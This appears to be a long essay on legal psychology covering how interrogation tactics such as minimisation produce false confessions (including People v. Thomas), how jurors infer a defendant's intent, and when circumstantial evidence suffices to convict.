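Late in a Reid interrogation, the detective offers the suspect a more forgivable version of the crime. Kassin and colleagues give the example "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Both answers admit the killing. The tactic is common enough that *The Decision to Confess Falsely* (Ofshe and Leo, 1997) has a section on this "accident scenario technique".

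The suspect's choice reveals very little about what he was thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 in 100 people who killed on purpose would choose "accident", as would 99 in 100 who killed by accident. That answer would have a likelihood ratio for intent of about 0.96, so it would barely help the defence. It still helps the prosecution because it places the suspect at the scene, and jurors who reject the claim of an accident may infer intent from the rest of the evidence.

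The detective may also suggest a state of mind that sounds like an excuse but is legally a guilty one. For example, he might say that a father was exhausted, the baby would not stop crying and the father "just snapped". A man who snaps can still intend serious harm, which is enough for murder in England. If the father agrees, his signed statement will describe a motive, a burst of anger and a violent act. A juror who reads it may think that only the father could have known what he felt, although the description came from the detective.

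In *Police Interrogations and Confessions*, Kassin and McNall (1991) studied how people understand such excuses. In two experiments, undergraduates read an interrogation in which the detective promised leniency, threatened punishment, played down the crime (*minimisation*), exaggerated the evidence and the charges (*maximisation*) or did none of these. Minimisation led the students to expect a light sentence, as an explicit promise did. In a third experiment, mock jurors discounted a confession that followed a threat, but confessions that followed a promise or minimisation significantly increased their conviction rate.

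These results help explain why a suspect might accept the "accident" version, and why a jury might then hold it against him. They do not show that suspects adopt the state of mind the detective suggests, because the students read about someone else's interrogation and estimated his sentence.

Later experiments by Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste found that minimisation had a modest effect on expected sentences, about a third of a standard deviation, according to Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession*. Moral excuses worked by making the crime seem less serious, and readers did not take them as a promise of leniency. This makes the effect harder to correct. A warning not to expect leniency corrected readers' expectations after an explicit promise, but not after minimisation.

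### Experiments with innocent and guilty suspects

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) reported the first experiment to produce false confessions in a laboratory. Students typed letters at a fast or slow pace after being warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing the key. For some students, an accomplice of the researchers claimed to have seen them press it.

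Overall, 69 per cent of the students signed a confession. The false eyewitness raised the proportion from 48 to 94 per cent, and some students came to believe they had pressed the key. But all the students were innocent, so there was no rate of true confessions to compare with these figures. They were also accused of an accident that a fast typist could easily have without noticing. The NACDL, an American association of criminal defence lawyers, acknowledges that some courts have found no merit in the experiment. Those courts went too far, because the experiment shows that false evidence can make people doubt their own memory. But it provides little evidence about confessions to deliberate acts.

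*Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (Russano, Meissner and colleagues, 2005) dealt with both problems. The researchers told students to solve some logic problems with a partner and others alone. The partner, who worked for the researchers, asked some students for help with a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and most gave it. She did not ask the other students, who remained innocent. An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then accused every student of sharing answers and asked them to sign a statement.

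With some students he used minimisation, telling them, for instance, that he was sure they hadn't realised "what a big deal it was". He offered some a deal in which they could settle the matter by returning for an unpaid session instead of facing an angry professor. After exclusions, 296 students remained. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Approach | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Likelihood ratio of a confession |
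| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

If a student was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before questioning, a confession raised the probability of guilt to 88 per cent when the experimenter used neither tactic, but to only 67 per cent when he used both. Denials were stronger evidence of innocence when he used both tactics. Guilty students were then 0.23 times as likely as innocent ones to refuse to confess, compared with 0.57 times when he used neither.

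The exact ratios are uncertain because the groups were small. Each condition had roughly 37 innocent students, so the 6 per cent represents about two people. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference in how the tactics affected guilty and innocent students. But the ratio can fall even without such a difference, because the guilty students' confession rate started at 46 per cent and could not much more than double, while the innocent students' rate started at 6 per cent and could rise many times over.

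A meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite also found that, compared with direct questioning, minimisation multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.61 and presenting false evidence multiplied them by 2.88. If 10 per cent of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, these figures imply that about 22 per cent would confess under minimisation and about 24 per cent would confess when presented with false evidence.

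Russano's students had either broken the rule deliberately or not broken it. But the researchers recorded only whether they signed a confession, so the experiment tested confessions to an act. To test confessions to a state of mind, researchers would have to accuse people who had caused some harm by accident and see how many they could persuade to say they had meant it.

### The confession in *People v. Thomas*

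In *People v. Thomas*, detectives supplied nearly everything in the suspect's confession, including its account of his state of mind. On 21 September 2008, Adrian Thomas's wife found their four-month-old son Matthew unresponsive at home in Troy, New York. An emergency doctor thought septic shock from an infection was the most likely explanation. A doctor at a second hospital told the authorities that someone had hit or thrown the baby. Police interrogated Thomas for about nine and a half hours in two sessions. Between the sessions, he spent about 15 hours in a secure psychiatric unit because he had talked about suicide.

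Chief Judge Lippman (2014), in *People v Thomas*, describes how Thomas's account changed:

- At first he denied hurting Matthew at all. The officers falsely said that his wife blamed him, and threatened to bring her in from the hospital. He agreed to "take the fall" for her, but still said that neither of them had harmed the baby.
- Doctors pronounced Matthew brain dead before the second session. The officers told Thomas that Matthew was alive and that an explanation might save him. Thomas said that he had accidentally dropped Matthew a few inches into his crib, and had bumped heads with him.
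- A second officer told him that only far greater force could have caused the injuries. Sergeant Adam Mason then suggested that Thomas, upset because his wife had berated him about being unemployed, had thrown Matthew onto a low mattress. Thomas eventually agreed that he had done this on three days.

Mason gave Thomas a clipboard to hold as if it were the baby and asked for a demonstration. He told Thomas to think about his wife calling him a loser, to "let that aggression build up" and not to "sugar coat it". The jury watched the demonstration on video. Thomas was following instructions on how angry to look, but a juror might take his force and anger as evidence of what he had felt at home.

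Prosecutors charged Thomas with depraved indifference murder, which in this case required proof that he had recklessly created a grave risk of serious injury to the baby, with depraved indifference to human life. They did not have to prove that he wanted to hurt Matthew, which made Mason's reassurances especially misleading. Thomas protested repeatedly that he was being asked to admit harming his son on purpose, and each time Mason answered that it had not been intentional. Thomas could therefore believe he was denying a crime while describing one. At the officers' prompting, he went from saying he had accidentally dropped the baby a few inches to saying he had hurled him down in a temper, which can be murder.

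The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years to life, according to The Village Voice's *High Court Orders New Trial for Murder Suspect Coerced into Confession*. An intermediate court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the lie about saving Matthew was unlikely to produce false information because parents in that position would tell doctors the truth. This is plausible if the father knows what happened, but one who doesn't know has no true answer to give, and the more he wants to save his son, the more likely he is to accept whatever answer the police suggest.

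New York's highest court unanimously reversed the conviction in February 2014. The officers had told Thomas 67 times that what happened was an accident, 14 times that they would not arrest him and 8 times that he would be going home. They had also told him about 21 times that his explanation could help save his son. The court held that these deceptions and the threat against his wife made the confession involuntary, and that the Constitution excludes an involuntary confession even if it is probably true.

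The court also found a substantial risk that the confession was false, which is a separate ground for exclusion under New York law. Lippman wrote that there was "not a single inculpatory fact" in it that the police had not suggested. The confession matched the doctors' theory, but Mason had told Thomas that theory, so it would probably have matched whether or not Thomas had thrown the baby.

The prosecution's medical experts relied on brain swelling and bleeding in the eyes, but also on Thomas's own account of what he had done, so their opinions were not fully independent of the confession. A juror who treated the confession and those opinions as two separate proofs would partly be counting the detectives' theory twice. Defence experts blamed an infection for the death. The court ordered a new trial without the confession. It did not find that Thomas was innocent, and it accepted that the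 evidence was legally sufficient with the confession included.

### How many confessions are false

Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions made in the United States between 1971 and 2002. They recognised four kinds of proof:

- Nobody had committed a crime, for instance because the supposed victim was alive.
- The suspect could not physically have done it.
- The police caught the real culprit.
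- Scientific tests, such as DNA, cleared the suspect.

All four methods of proving a confession false concern whether a crime happened and who did it. If a man fired the gun but falsely confessed that he meant to, none of them would reveal the falsehood. Lists of proven false confessions will therefore miss nearly all confessions that are false only about intent, so they can't show how common such confessions are.

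False confessions are worryingly common among known wrongful convictions. Kassin and colleagues report that the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, recorded more than 3,600 cases from 1989 to 2024. About 13 per cent of the people exonerated had confessed, rising to 23 per cent in homicide cases. A newer European registry has 136 cases from 20 countries, and 37 per cent of those cases involved false confessions. As prosecutors can fairly point out, the proportion of all confessions that are false may be much smaller.

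They can also point out that interrogations produce many confessions that nobody has shown to be false. When Leo observed 182 interrogations in California, 64 per cent of the suspects incriminated themselves. The proven false confessions also came from unusually long interrogations. In the 47 cases where Drizin and Leo knew the length, the average was 16.3 hours, while police in a North American survey reported that their typical session lasted 1.6 hours. But registries miss many false confessions, including those of people whom the police cleared before trial or who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

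Even an interrogation method that often makes innocent people confess can produce mostly true confessions if most suspects are guilty. Suppose that police interrogate 1,000 suspects, 800 of them guilty, and get confessions at the same rates as in Russano's experiment. Without minimisation or a deal, they would get 368 true confessions and 12 false ones. With minimisation alone, they would get 648 true and 36 false, so about 95 per cent of the confessions would be true. Adding a deal to minimisation would produce only 48 more true confessions and 50 more false ones.

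The prosecution's case for minimisation is therefore stronger than critics sometimes suggest, at least for confessions to an act. But the experiment gives no reason to expect confessions about intent to be as accurate. Real suspects also face much harsher consequences than the students did, which should make innocent people more reluctant to confess. However, they are also under much longer and more intense pressure, which should make them less reluctant.

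### Recording and limits on deception

About 30 American states now require police to record interrogations in custody, for some or all crimes. Legislation that took effect in 1986 introduced recording in England and Wales. Recording does not stop detectives from pressuring a suspect. Police recorded Thomas's whole interrogation, yet he confessed, a jury convicted him and the first appeal court saw nothing wrong. But the highest court could count the false assurances and trace each detail of the confession to the officer who first suggested it only because the recording was complete. A video of the demonstration alone would have been much more damaging to Thomas and much less informative. A complete recording is especially important for intent because a court usually cannot test a suspect's description of his thoughts against physical evidence, but it can check whether that description came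 from him or from the police.

In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to lie to suspects about evidence, which police in much of the world may not do. Since 2021, several American states have restricted deception, but only when police question young people, so those laws would not have helped Thomas. A ban that covered adults would have stopped the officers from claiming that his wife had blamed him, but it might not have stopped them from calling the injuries an accident, because a detective can present that as a sympathetic guess. Kassin and colleagues therefore also want limits on minimisation that implies leniency.

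Such limits would probably prevent some true confessions, as they would have with Russano's guilty students. The police in England and Wales use a different approach called PEACE, in which officers prepare, explain the interview, obtain the suspect's account and test it against what they know. If the officer asks an open question about the suspect's thinking at the time without first suggesting an answer, a guilty suspect can still lie, but a jury will know that the account is his own.

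## How jurors decide what a defendant was thinking

Jurors have to weigh what a defendant says about his own thoughts against the rest of the evidence. Judges tell them which inferences they may draw and how sure they must be, but not how to combine separate facts into a conclusion about what someone was thinking. Psychologists have used mock trials and short written cases to study how people do this.

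### The story model

The most influential account is the story model, which the American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain that witnesses describe events out of order and with gaps, so jurors construct a story that makes sense of what they have heard. They then base their verdict on the story and not directly on the evidence. The model has three stages:

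- Building a story. Jurors combine the evidence with what they know about similar events, and fill the gaps with inferences about motives and goals. A juror in Woolmington's case might decide that he was jealous, shortened the gun so that he could hide it, and shot Violet when she refused to come home.
- Learning the verdict categories. The judge explains what each possible verdict requires, usually at the end of the trial.
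- Matching the story to a verdict. The juror looks for the category that fits best. The story about jealousy already includes an intention to kill, so it fits murder. If no category fits well enough, the juror acquits.

On this account, jurors attribute an intention to the defendant while working out what happened, often before the judge has defined intent. A juror who thinks Woolmington went to the house to stage a suicide threat has already decided that the shot was an accident, so the definition of murder will make little difference to her.

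According to Hastie and Pennington, jurors who think of several stories prefer the one that accounts for more of the evidence (coverage) and is more coherent. A coherent story doesn't contradict itself or the evidence the juror believes, fits how the world usually works, and has no important parts missing. Jurors are less confident in a story if another is also coherent.

The trial of O.J. Simpson, a former American football star, shows how the same fact can fit two stories. In 1995, a Los Angeles jury acquitted him of murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and Ronald Goldman. Simpson had been cheerful early on the evening of the killings. In the prosecution's story, he had been furious with Nicole and his mood improved once he had decided to kill her, while in the defence's, he was cheerful because nothing was wrong. His mood was therefore poor evidence of intent, but each side could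 use it to make its story more complete.

A story's completeness can also mislead jurors about its probability. "He shot her on purpose because he was jealous" cannot be more probable than "he shot her on purpose", since it adds a claim that might be false. But it is a better story, which helps explain why prosecutors work hard to prove a motive that the law doesn't require. Jurors' preference for complete stories may also be one reason they are reluctant to convict on statistics alone.

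Hastie and Pennington say that their model would have predicted Simpson's acquittal if they had known enough about the jurors and how they saw the evidence. The case is a weak test of the model, because it is easy to find a story that explains a verdict once the verdict is known. Experiments in which researchers control the evidence are more informative.

### Changing the order of the evidence

OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes two such experiments by Pennington and Hastie. In one, they tested people's memory of the evidence after they had reached a verdict. People who voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember statements that followed from that story but had never been presented to them. People who voted not guilty made the same kind of mistake in favour of the defence. This suggests that people remember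 a story and forget which parts they inferred, although the verdict may have influenced their memories.

The other experiment tested whether stories influence verdicts. About 130 students listened to recorded evidence from a murder case in which a man had stabbed another during a fight and claimed self-defence. Everyone heard the same statements, but the researchers presented each side's evidence to some students in the order that side said the events had happened (story order), and to others witness by witness, as in a real trial. The table gives the percentage of students who found the man guilty of murder.

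| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order of the evidence made a large difference, 47 percentage points, but this compares two trials in which only one side could present its evidence as a story. When both sides used the same kind of order, the conviction rate was about 60 per cent, whichever order it was. Each group contained only about 32 students, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment gives lawyers a good reason to present their evidence chronologically, but it does not show that juries convict twice as often whenever prosecutors do so.

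Later experiments by the same researchers made it less likely that memory explained the effect. How easily people could construct a story still affected their verdicts, even though they remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. But when asked for a judgement after each block of evidence, people adjusted their opinions step by step. They seem to rely on stories most when they give a single verdict at the end, as courts require.

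### Telling the four mental states apart

At the matching stage, jurors need to understand the mental states that separate one verdict from another. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether ordinary Americans can distinguish the Model Penal Code's four grades of culpability. They wrote 30 short scenarios about a man called John who causes some harm, from spilling coffee on junk mail to killing someone. Each scenario had five versions, one for each grade and one in which John was blameless. Only the middle sentence changed. For example, John might drop planks on a bike trail because he wants to hurt cyclists, or leave them there while aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them.

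In the sorting experiment, 201 people each read one version of every scenario, with the legal definitions in front of them, and chose the definition that best matched John's state of mind. The table shows their answers, as reprinted in a follow-up study, *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014).

| John's actual state of mind | Chose purpose | Chose knowledge | Chose recklessness | Chose negligence | Chose blameless |
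| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | 78% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Knowledge | 9% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Recklessness | 5% | 42% | 40% | 12% | 1% |
| Negligence | 2% | 5% | 31% | 48% | 15% |
| Blameless | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 88% |

People did better in every category than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so they understood something about each one. But they called reckless behaviour "knowing" slightly more often than they called it "reckless". They answered "knowing" for 50 per cent of the knowing scenarios and 42 per cent of the reckless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If a scenario is equally likely to describe knowledge or recklessness, that answer raises the probability of knowledge only from 50 to 54 per cent. The answer "purposeful" was better at separating purpose from knowledge, as people were about 8.7 times as likely to give it for a purposeful scenario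 as for a knowing one.

Nine criminal law professors classified the scenarios with 84 per cent accuracy. This suggests that the scenarios were clear enough for trained readers to tell apart, though the professors had spent their careers learning to look for the differences.

Other participants rated from 0 to 9 how much punishment John deserved. They punished purpose most, then knowledge and recklessness, then negligence, and blameless conduct least. But they gave significantly different punishments for knowledge and recklessness in only six of the 30 scenarios, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. Giving them the legal definitions did not change this. Even people who sorted at least 75 per cent of the scenarios correctly did not clearly punish knowledge more than recklessness.

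Earlier studies disagreed about whether people make these distinctions. In 1992, Laurence Severance and colleagues found that 46 undergraduates could reliably separate only intent and negligence. Paul Robinson and John Darley later found that people assigned more punishment for knowledge than for recklessness. But as Shen and colleagues point out, Robinson and Darley showed each person every version of the same story, which made the differences obvious. People may recognize the distinction when they see the versions together but overlook it when they see only one, as jurors do.

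### Better wording

Ginther and colleagues then tested whether clearer language would improve accuracy, using 1,613 new participants. They removed the phrase "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness because it might suggest that a person who acts knowingly does not also disregard a risk. They also removed "unjustified" from the definitions of recklessness and negligence. Accuracy rose from 40 to 47 per cent for recklessness and from 48 to 63 per cent for negligence, but fell from 88 to 78 per cent for blameless conduct.

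Changing the scenarios helped more. When John realised that harm was "very likely" but acted anyway, 42 per cent of people correctly called him reckless, compared with 70 per cent when he realised there was "some risk". This is partly because the new scenarios were easier, since "some risk" is further from practical certainty than "very likely". A real defendant who thought harm was very likely will still be hard to classify, however well the judge defines the terms.

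The new definitions did not widen the gap in punishment. The average rating was 4.9 for knowledge and 4.8 for recklessness. The researchers therefore suggest that people can learn to see the difference but don't think it matters much morally. This is a more serious problem for the Code than poor wording, because clearer instructions cannot make jurors care about a distinction they consider unimportant.

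Their later article, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther et al., 2018), is more encouraging about people's ability to apply the Code. With little or no training, participants largely followed its hierarchy. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. Jurors who think this way might convict a courier like Jewell for taking a chance on what was in the car, even if he was not willfully blind.

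### The difference in years

For most crimes, confusing knowledge with recklessness has no effect on the sentence, because the law treats them alike. Homicide is the main exception. Shen and colleagues, one of whom was a judge in Colorado, reported that a knowing killing there was second-degree murder, with a mandatory prison sentence of 16 to 48 years. A reckless killing was manslaughter, which normally carried two to six years, at least ten years less than a knowing killing, and could lead to probation.

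Juries often have to choose explicitly between knowledge and recklessness. If the prosecution charges a knowing killing, either side can usually ask the judge to let the jury consider reckless manslaughter as well. English jurors face a similar choice. In *Woollin*, the difference between a virtual certainty and a substantial risk separated murder from manslaughter, and many of the people in these experiments would have had trouble seeing that difference.

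The burden of proof should protect some defendants from this confusion. A juror who cannot decide between knowledge and recklessness has a reasonable doubt about knowledge and should convict only of the lesser crime. The sorting experiment did not test this protection, because it asked people to choose the best match and not whether they were sure. But the protection works only if jurors notice they are unsure, and someone who confuses the two categories may feel confident.

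### Blame and intention

The law expects jurors to decide what the defendant intended before they decide how much to blame him. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment suggesting that people also reason in the opposite direction. He asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. In one version, an employee warns the chairman that the programme will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care, and the programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman again says he doesn't care.

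When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of people said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped, only 23 per cent said that he had helped intentionally. He foresaw the side effect and was indifferent to it in both versions, so neither foresight nor indifference can explain the difference. Researchers have repeated the experiment many times, including in a 2018 project with thousands of people in many countries, and this pattern, known as the side-effect effect, is one of the most reliable findings in the field.

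The people who answered may not have been making a mistake. In everyday English, "intentionally" may partly mean that someone deserves blame for what he did. Most people's answer about the harmful programme also agrees with Lord Steyn's statement that a result foreseen as virtually certain is intended. But a juror reasons in a circle if he uses blame to find intention and then uses that intention to justify the blame.

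The problem is clearer when the risk is small. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley about an employer who sent a worker to do an emergency repair, during which the worker was electrocuted. Even when the employer thought there was only a 3 per cent chance of injury, 35 per cent of people said he had acted intentionally. The case was civil, but no legal definition of intention in England or the United States comes close to including a 3 per cent risk.

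One explanation is that harm makes people angry. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015) compared harmful and helpful versions of 40 scenarios, using questionnaires and brain scans. It concluded that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while a different process, based on what people normally do, leads them to deny that good ones are intentional. Only 20 people completed the scans, so the evidence about the brain is tentative.

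The American psychologist Mark Alicke proposed a broader theory that he called culpable control. It holds that when people disapprove of someone, they want to blame him, so they exaggerate how far he caused, foresaw or intended the harm. Alicke's best-known experiment described a man who had an accident while speeding home in bad weather. People were more likely to name him as its main cause if he was rushing to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide an anniversary present for them, even though the physical events were the same in both versions.

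The man's reason for speeding could be weak evidence about how he drove, since someone with cocaine in his house may be careless in other ways too. But American courts usually forbid this kind of inference from character, even when it is sound. Alicke's experiment also measured judgements about causes, so it supports his claim about intention only indirectly. Still, it suggests that disgust alone could have made the jurors in *Calnen* more willing to find an intention to kill.

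### Knowing how it turned out

Jurors also know that the harm happened, which can affect their judgement. *Hindsight bias* makes an event seem more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when people know exactly what information the decision-maker had.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1995 experiment in which they asked people whether the risk of a flood was high enough to require a city to pay for precautions. Of those who judged the risk in advance, 24 per cent thought it was. Of those who learned that the city had not taken the precautions and that a flood had followed, 57 per cent thought so. An instruction warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

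That experiment was about negligence, but the same bias can affect a finding of intention. The jurors who tried Jim Smith only had to ask what an ordinary person would have foreseen. Since the Criminal Justice Act 1967, English jurors in such a case have had to decide what the driver himself foresaw. If knowing that the victim died made them think serious injury had been 90 per cent likely when it had been 50 per cent likely, they would probably also overestimate the chance that the driver foresaw it.

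Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested outcome bias in 1988 by describing medical decisions to students. The students knew everything the doctor knew, including the risks of the operation, but they still rated the decision to operate as worse if the patient died. When jurors don't know all the facts, the outcome can be legitimate evidence. A fractured skull, for instance, can be evidence of how hard a father threw his child. But once jurors know how hard he threw the child, the death is no further evidence of what he was thinking.

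### Whether judges do better

Many defendants are tried by a judge without a jury, and the evidence is mixed on whether legal training helps. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges a description of a case and told them how an appeal had ended, varying the ending between judges. They then asked which ending had been most likely, and judges tended to choose the one they had been told about.

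The same researchers later found an exception. When judges decided whether police had enough evidence to justify a search, knowing that the search had uncovered something had little effect on their rulings. Judges make such decisions often and have detailed rules for them, and either might help them disregard what the search found.

Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) tested the side-effect effect on French professional judges, who were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was bad, and more likely still when it was very bad. Replacing jurors with judges would probably not stop moral judgement from influencing findings of intent, although judges usually have to give reasons that an appeal court can check.

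### Looking for knowledge in the brain

Even if observers struggle to distinguish knowledge from recklessness, the two might still differ in the mind of the person acting. Iris Vilares and colleagues (2017) looked for this difference with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. They scanned 40 people who were deciding, in a game, whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Sometimes the players knew that the suitcase contained contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. The researchers then trained a computer program to identify from the scans which situation a player had been in.

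The program could do so with considerable accuracy, but mainly when players learned the risk of contraband before the risk of a search. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020), an article by members of the research team, lists the importance of this order among its main findings. The effect of order suggests that the program was not detecting a single pattern that appears whenever someone acts knowingly.

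Even a much more accurate scan would not have helped the jury in *Jewell*. The researchers scanned people while they were making the decision, but nobody scans a courier as he drives up to the border. A scan months later could show only what his brain was doing in the scanner, perhaps while he remembered the drive or rehearsed his defence. The researchers could also check the program's answers because they knew what each player had been told, whereas a court cannot, because what the courier knew is what it is trying to establish.

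The experiment gives some support to lawyers who think that knowledge and recklessness are different states of mind. But it cannot show that knowledge deserves more punishment than recklessness, which is the part ordinary people seem to doubt.

### From the laboratory to the jury room

Most of these experiments leave out the hardest part of a juror's job, which is working out what a defendant was thinking from evidence such as a sawn-off gun or a strange smell in a car. Shen and colleagues told people what John was thinking, in words such as "aware" or "practically certain", and asked only which definition it matched. Real jurors could easily do worse. But a trial also gives them far more information than three sentences, and lawyers on both sides explain why the difference between the definitions matters.

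The people in the experiments also decided alone, and no one went to prison if they were wrong. Jurors who know that their verdict could send someone to prison for decades may think more carefully. Discussion could correct a juror's mistakes, particularly if another juror understands the judge's instructions and can explain them. It is less likely to help if most jurors start with the same misunderstanding, as they might with recklessness. Some researchers have tried to make their studies more realistic. In *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, for example, Reardon showed people a videotaped trial and had them deliberate for about 30 minutes.

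Some of these objections can be answered with data from real trials. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported that in about nine out of ten juries, the side with a majority on the first vote eventually won. Jurors' individual judgements before deliberation therefore matter a great deal, although the jurors in these cases had already sat through a whole trial.

Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 American criminal trials what verdict they would have given. The judges agreed with the jury 78 per cent of the time, and a smaller study in 2005 found a similar rate. In most of the remaining cases, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. These figures make it unlikely that verdicts depend mainly on which lawyer tells the better story, or that anger regularly leads juries to convict people whom judges would acquit. They are weaker evidence that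 juries judge intent correctly, because judges and jurors can agree by sharing the same bias, and many of these trials were about who committed the crime rather than what the defendant was thinking.

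## When circumstantial evidence is enough to convict

Trial judges can warn jurors about the dangers of drawing inferences from circumstantial evidence, and appeal judges can overturn a conviction if the evidence was too weak.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

The best-known warning about convicting on circumstantial evidence comes from *Hodge's Case* (1838), an English trial in which the prosecution had no other evidence that Hodge was the culprit. Baron Alderson told the jurors that the facts had to be consistent with Hodge's guilt and "inconsistent with any other rational conclusion", as the Supreme Court of Canada recounts in *R. v. Villaroman* (2016). He worried that the mind may "take a pleasure in adapting circumstances to one another" and strain them a little to make them fit.

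Alderson's warning may seem redundant, since jurors who see a reasonable innocent explanation already have a reasonable doubt. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a similar instruction is "confusing and incorrect" when the judge has properly explained reasonable doubt. The Court reasoned that circumstantial evidence can point to the wrong conclusion, but so can eyewitness testimony.

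The defendants in *Holland* were a married couple who ran a hotel. In 1948 their wealth grew by about $32,000, but they reported only about $10,000 of taxable income. They said they had been living off old savings, including $104,000 in cash from before 1933, which they had kept in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box. Prosecutors had no direct evidence against this story, but they argued that people with that much cash would not have lost their furniture over an unpaid $92.20 or lived apart for eight years to save money.

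The Court upheld the convictions but did not abandon the idea behind *Hodge*. If prosecutors rely entirely on a calculation of someone's wealth, they have to refute his reasonable explanations and follow up leads that could clear him. They must also prove that he evaded tax willfully. Underreported income alone does not prove this, because he may have made an honest mistake. The Hollands had repeatedly underreported their income by large amounts and left some of it out of their books, which is much harder to explain as an honest mistake.

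Canadian judges do not have to use Alderson's words either, but in *Villaroman* Justice Cromwell explained why a warning like his is often useful. It addresses how jurors become sure, while the instruction on reasonable doubt covers only how sure they must be. For example, someone who sees a wet road may conclude that it has rained, and reconsider only when she notices that the sidewalks are dry. This is a good answer to the objection that the warning is redundant, because a juror may feel certain only because she has not thought of another explanation.

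Cromwell also rejected an older view that an innocent explanation must rest on proven facts, since the defendant would then have to prove those facts. The explanation can rest on a gap in the prosecution's evidence, but it must be reasonable, and prosecutors do not have to disprove every conjecture.

A technician repairing Oswald Villaroman's laptop found child pornography on it, and the prosecution had to prove that Villaroman knew it was there. The files had explicit titles, and a user had to search for them and click on them to download them. Someone had changed the settings so that the files went into the music folder, and had watched some of the videos. The only user account was in Villaroman's name. The trial judge accepted that the two people he lived with had not downloaded the files, and convicted him. Alberta's Court of Appeal acquitted him because of gaps in the evidence about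 who had controlled the computer. The Supreme Court of Canada set aside the acquittal, holding that the trial judge could reasonably exclude the innocent explanations, and sent the case back for a decision on whether the police search was lawful.

### Sufficiency on appeal

An appeal court usually asks whether the evidence could support a conviction, not whether it would have convicted. In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt.

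The defendant had shot Mary Houston Cole, a jail employee who had befriended him while he was a prisoner. He said that she had attacked him with a knife, that he had fired warning shots and reloaded, and that the gun then went off in a struggle. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him of first-degree murder, which in Virginia required premeditation. A lower federal court had upheld the conviction because he had taken the time to reload and had shot her twice, which was at least *some* evidence that he intended to kill her.

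In Jackson v. Virginia (1979), the Supreme Court rejected the "some evidence" test as too weak, because almost any relevant fact would satisfy it. The Court asked instead whether any rational factfinder could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and it upheld Jackson's murder conviction under that test. Jackson, who had reloaded his gun before the fatal shooting, said the victim had attacked him with a knife. A frightened man might also reload, but the trial judge was entitled to disbelieve the story about the knife, and without it the reloading looks much more like preparation to kill.

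The test therefore protects defendants mainly against irrational verdicts. A conviction can stand even if half of all sensible jurors would acquit on the same evidence. Federal judges reviewing a state prisoner's case must also defer to the state court's ruling on sufficiency, as the U.S. Supreme Court emphasised in *Coleman v. Johnson* (2012).

| Case | Question for jurors | Question for appeal judges |
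| --- | --- | --- |
| *Hodge* | Is guilt the only rational conclusion? | |
| *Holland* | Is there proof beyond reasonable doubt? | |
| *Jackson* | | Could any rational person have found such proof? |
| *Villaroman* | Is guilt the only reasonable inference? | Could a trial judge or jury reasonably have thought so? |

### Chains and ropes

Some evidence depends on a chain of inferences, all of which have to hold, as with the four inferences from flight in *Myers*. When customs officers find the message "it's in the doors" on a courier's phone, that shows she knew about the drugs only if the phone was hers, she had read the message and she understood what "it" was.

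In *United States v. Nelson* (1969), the Ninth Circuit called an absolute ban on basing one inference on another "wholly irrational", though defendants have sometimes argued for such a ban. The court seems right, because a long chain of nearly certain inferences can be more reliable than a short chain that includes a weak one.

Other evidence works like a rope, whose strands can together bear a weight that would break any one of them. Chief Baron Pollock made this comparison in the English case *R v Exall* (1866). Each independent item of evidence multiplies the odds of a fact, so the odds can grow much faster than the number of items. Judge Dick understated how fast the odds can grow when he instructed an American federal jury that independent circumstances from different sources increase the probability of a fact "in proportion to the number" of them.

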